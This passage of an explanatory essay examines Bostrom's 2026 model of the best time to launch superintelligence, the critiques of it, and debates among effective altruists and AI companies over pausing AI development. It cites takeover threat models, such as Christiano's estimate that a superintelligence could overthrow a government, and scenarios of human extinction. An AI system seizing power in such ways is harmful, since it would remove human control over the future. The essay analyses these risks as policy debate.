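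His model counts only people who are alive now and looks for the launch date that gives them the longest expected lives. Without superintelligence, he gives the average person 40 more years. With it, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of 1 ÷ 0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If a launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, launching now is better than never launching when

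(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

People can also wait while researchers make the machine safer. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth every year. In the first year it drops to 45%, which adds 5% of 1,400 years, or 70 years, to expected life. But the average person has about a 2.5% chance of dying during that year and losing a 50% chance of 1,400 years, which reduces expected life by 17.5 years. Waiting is therefore worthwhile at first, but each further year removes less risk and postpones a safer launch. In Bostrom's table, the best time to launch is after 9.4 years. On his assumptions, the risk is then about 19%, and about a fifth of the people alive at the start have died. Expected remaining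 life, counted from the start, is about 910 years, compared with 700 for an immediate launch.

Bostrom repeats the calculation with other assumptions about what people value. The table gives the best waiting time when research reduces the risk by 10% a year. Each column includes the changes made in the columns to its left.

| Starting risk | Years of life only | Future years discounted by 3% a year | Life after launch twice as good | Extra years worth less in a long life |
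|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | None | None |
| 20% | 8.1 months | 2.6 years | None | 1.1 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years | 11.1 years | 12.5 years |
| 95% | 15.5 years | 17.4 years | 12.8 years | 14.1 years |

The last column accounts for risk aversion, since few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them. The changes partly cancel out, and at this rate of progress none of them lengthens the wait from years to centuries. But if progress is slower and research removes only 0.1% of the risk each year, the best wait is 142 years, given a 50% starting risk and a 3% discount rate.

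Bostrom's practical advice, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", also assumes that safety research will go fastest just after the machine exists, when researchers can study it directly. In one scenario, the machine is five years away. Research reduces the risk by 10% a year until then, at a rate of 70% a year for the next 0.3 years, by 25% over the following year, and more slowly after that. Starting from a 20% risk, the best pause is 3.6 months. But if people could also shorten the five-year wait, the best plan would be to skip it, pause for 1.3 years and launch. By those rates, everyone would accept roughly a 10% risk of death instead of 8% in return for launching four years sooner.

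### A short pause and the fear of a permanent one

Bostrom has also favoured a late, short pause in interviews. In July 2026 he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that a brief slowdown just before superintelligence could make it much safer, according to *#2525*, Shortform's summary of the episode. But he doubted that voluntary slowdowns were feasible, given commercial pressure and competition with China. In 2025 he had said that he was impressed by the speed of recent progress, according to Al-Sibai's *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning* (2025). In November 2026 he again stressed what people could gain. IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* (2026) gives his figure for lifespans as 1,200 to 1,400 years.

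The paper lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Work might move to less careful countries or to the military. Computing power might accumulate during the pause and cause explosive progress when it ended. The last danger on the list is that a brief moratorium becomes a permanent ban and people never get the benefits. Bostrom illustrates how this could happen unintentionally with a swimmer who has resolved to go in but balks at the cold water. Each time the launch date arrived, the people in charge could think "not today". They would probably be neither very old nor very ill, so they could wait, and by the time waiting became dangerous for them, younger people might have replaced them.

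Bostrom therefore prefers that a leading company pause only for as long as its lead lasts, because such a pause ends when a competitor catches up. He concedes that the leaders are at most a few months ahead, so the pause would be short. The pause he most worries would become permanent is the strictly enforced worldwide ban that Yudkowsky and Soares want, because it would leave nowhere for work to continue. He gives no probability that a pause would become permanent, which makes it hard to compare that danger with the danger of launching too soon.

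### Whom the calculation counts

Bostrom's answer changes a great deal if future generations count. He cites *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021), an EA Forum post that considers the same question for humanity's whole future. In that case, the reason not to wait is the chance that something else destroys humanity first, rather than the deaths of individuals. If that chance is 0.1% a year, and the risk from AI again starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, people should wait about 38 years instead of nine, until the risk from AI is about 1%. Binder was surprised how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent. Bostrom's method, applied only to people now alive, can justify risks many times higher.

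This explains much of the shock at a paper by Bostrom, who had written "Astronomical Waste". But he also considered people now alive in that article, and he ends *Superintelligence* by making existential risk the main moral priority "at least from an impersonal and secular perspective". In 2026 he set aside an analysis from that perspective and said it might never get done.

When Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, rationalists argued with him in the comments. Jan Kulveit, who had worked at FHI, objected that even people who care only about the living want more than long, pleasant lives, because they also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. He predicted that readers would forget the paper's qualifications and remember its surgery analogy. Bostrom agreed that this was plausible. He said he would not defend the paper's moral viewpoint as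 correct, but thought it might deserve a place in a "moral parliament", an idea he had tried out on Overcoming Bias in 2009.

Oliver Habryka, who had defended parts of Bostrom's apology three years earlier, was much harsher about the paper. He compared its moral viewpoint to that of someone willing to kill others to survive, and complained that Bostrom often wrote as if he were making no moral assumption. The paper's wording supports that complaint. In the copy on his website, Bostrom writes that it becomes "clear" that life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon, while in the LessWrong copy he writes "plausible". Both statements depend on the risk staying below the model's limit.

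Habryka also argued that by this reasoning any earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim hope of immortality. Bostrom's formula does not quite imply that, because a gamble needs at least a 3% chance of success to beat 40 ordinary years of life. But a gamble with a 4% chance would be worth taking under the formula, and most people would probably find that as alarming as Habryka does. Bostrom answered that governments, too, care much more about living citizens than about everyone who might ever exist. Habryka replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

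Others in the LessWrong thread pointed to outcomes the model omits, such as a few powerful people using an obedient superintelligence to keep everyone else in servitude, which could be worse than death. Another commenter asked how likely ordinary medicine is to extend life without superintelligence. Bostrom acknowledges that if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, the best time to launch superintelligence might be 50 years away. But he treats this as a special case and never estimates its probability.

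Häggström, who names Bostrom among the thinkers who most influenced him on AI, calls Bostrom's paper accelerationist in *Full speed ahead!* (2026). He thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anybody takes a risk with everyone's life. Bostrom told Kulveit that one can analyse a choice without deciding who should make it. That is a fair defence of the calculation, but it does not explain why the paper leaves out consent.

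Häggström also feared that the paper would encourage Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Jack Clark, one of Amodei's co-founders, had read it by mid-February. He headed his summary in his newsletter, Import AI (2026), "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it". Kulveit's prediction about readers had quickly come true, although Clark did mention the case for slowing down at the end.

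### Effective altruists, pauses and AI companies

Effective altruists have no common policy on slowing AI, and people in or near the movement disagree mostly about how long a slowdown would have to last. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so the two countries need an agreement. If China refused, he would have the United States resume work as slowly as it could without losing. His pause is therefore conditional, unlike the ban that Yudkowsky and Soares propose.

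Paul Christiano, a former associate of both Yudkowsky's institute and FHI, joined OpenAI's board in 2026. In an interview (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he said he sees a one-in-three chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down. Speaking as a private citizen, he said AI companies should stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise, he argued, China could steal the technology, and a company that saw its models going wrong could no longer slow down.

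Amodei's position is closer to Bostrom's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up, but he has called stopping infeasible and undesirable. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the rationalist Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the most frustrating thing about Amodei's essays is that Amodei asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, without really arguing for it. Some LessWrong users oppose any pause. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress depends on investors' momentum, so a pause would probably bring a long AI winter. wolajacy also repeats Bostrom's reversal of the book's title almost word for word.

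Effective altruists have been involved in these companies for years. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and received a seat on its board. Jaan Tallinn, whom Globaia lists as a leading rationalist, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Bankman-Fried later invested about $500 million. The usual argument for taking a job there is that if a company will build powerful AI anyway, a careful employee may make it safer than whoever would otherwise have had the job. Amodei makes the same argument for a whole company, saying that staying out would leave the technology to authoritarian powers or less careful rivals. The argument fails if an additional company makes the others hurry, or if careful people become less careful once their savings depend on the company's success.

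Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, thinks the movement has become too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI. He wants humanists to take the lead instead. His first charge is about money and careers, and the investments partly support it. But some people with ties to these companies still speak out. Christiano called for a halt to algorithmic progress after joining OpenAI's board, and Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, has become one of the best-known people warning about the AI race. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies ask the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI development.

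Williams could correctly reply that the signatories asked for the ability to slow down later, not for anyone to slow down now. That request is also what one would expect from people who fear that a company slowing down alone would merely lose its place. A conflict of interest does not show that advice is wrong, but it is a good reason to check it against the advice of people with nothing to gain.

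In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) argues that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a universe full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to bring it about. Bostrom's paper suggests that this cannot be the only danger, because he finds very high risks acceptable while counting only living people. Counting the whole future usually favours more caution, as Binder's model shows, but only if an AI victory would destroy the future's value. Someone who thinks those AIs might lead wonderful lives has less reason to fear their victory, and Hendrycks is right to worry about people who think this way. Bostrom's definition of existential risk does not exclude this view, as Torres's criticism of longtermists suggests.

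### Have Bostrom and Yudkowsky changed places?

In 1998 Yudkowsky wanted superintelligence soon, while Bostrom asked for precautions. They have since nearly swapped policies, though some of the beliefs behind those policies have not changed. In 2026 Yudkowsky proposes a ban, and Bostrom argues against it by citing the number of people who die each day, a point Yudkowsky had raised in their debate.

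| Question | Yudkowsky, 1998 | Yudkowsky, 2025 | Bostrom, 1998 | Bostrom, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should people build it soon? | Yes | No | Perhaps, with all the precautions time allows | Approach quickly, then pause briefly |
| Will it behave well by default? | Very probably | Almost certainly not | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |
| Does delay make success likelier? | No | Yes, if it is very long | It depends | Yes, especially just before full use |
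| Can people stop? | No | Yes, by treaty | Better to steer than to stop | Briefly, though he doubts voluntary slowdowns |

Yudkowsky changed his mind on two factual questions, whether a superintelligence would be moral and whether waiting helps. But in 1998 he already cared far more about the probability of success than about the date. Someone with those priorities who came to expect almost certain failure would ask for a very long delay.

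Bostrom's position has changed less. In 1998 he was already willing to wait if that made people then alive much safer, and waiting is also best in that case under his 2026 model. If the risk starts at 50% and research removes 90% of it each year, the best wait is 1.7 years. He was also weighing whether to speed up or slow down the development of superintelligence as early as 2003. His emphasis has changed, however, because the interests of people already alive were one consideration among several in 1998 and are the only one he counts in the 2026 paper.

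Bostrom's friendships with effective altruists have lasted better than one might expect. He thanks ten people for comments on the paper, including Ord and Sandberg. He also thanks Owen Cotton-Barratt, whose resignation letter he had called a facepalm, and Max Dalton, a former head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which condemned Bostrom in 2023. He thanks nobody from MIRI, but he presented the argument on the forum that Yudkowsky founded and answered his critics there.

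Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the effective altruists who work on AI still agree that people could build superintelligence, perhaps soon, that its intelligence would not guarantee good motives, and that a bad outcome could be irreversible. Most of them also think a safe superintelligence would be among the best things that could happen, which is why even Yudkowsky and Soares seem to want one eventually. Someone who doubts that it would be so good, as Williams's humanists may, has less reason to accept any of the risk.

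Much of the remaining disagreement between the two men is about numbers that nobody can yet measure. Bostrom writes that his conclusion holds even on highly pessimistic assumptions, but his tables include cases where it fails. With a 99% risk and no progress in safety research, the best policy is never to launch. If research removed 0.1% of the risk each year, the best wait would be 58 years, or 825 years with a 3% discount. Yudkowsky could count only people now alive, as Bostrom does, put his own estimates into the model, and still favour something very like a ban.
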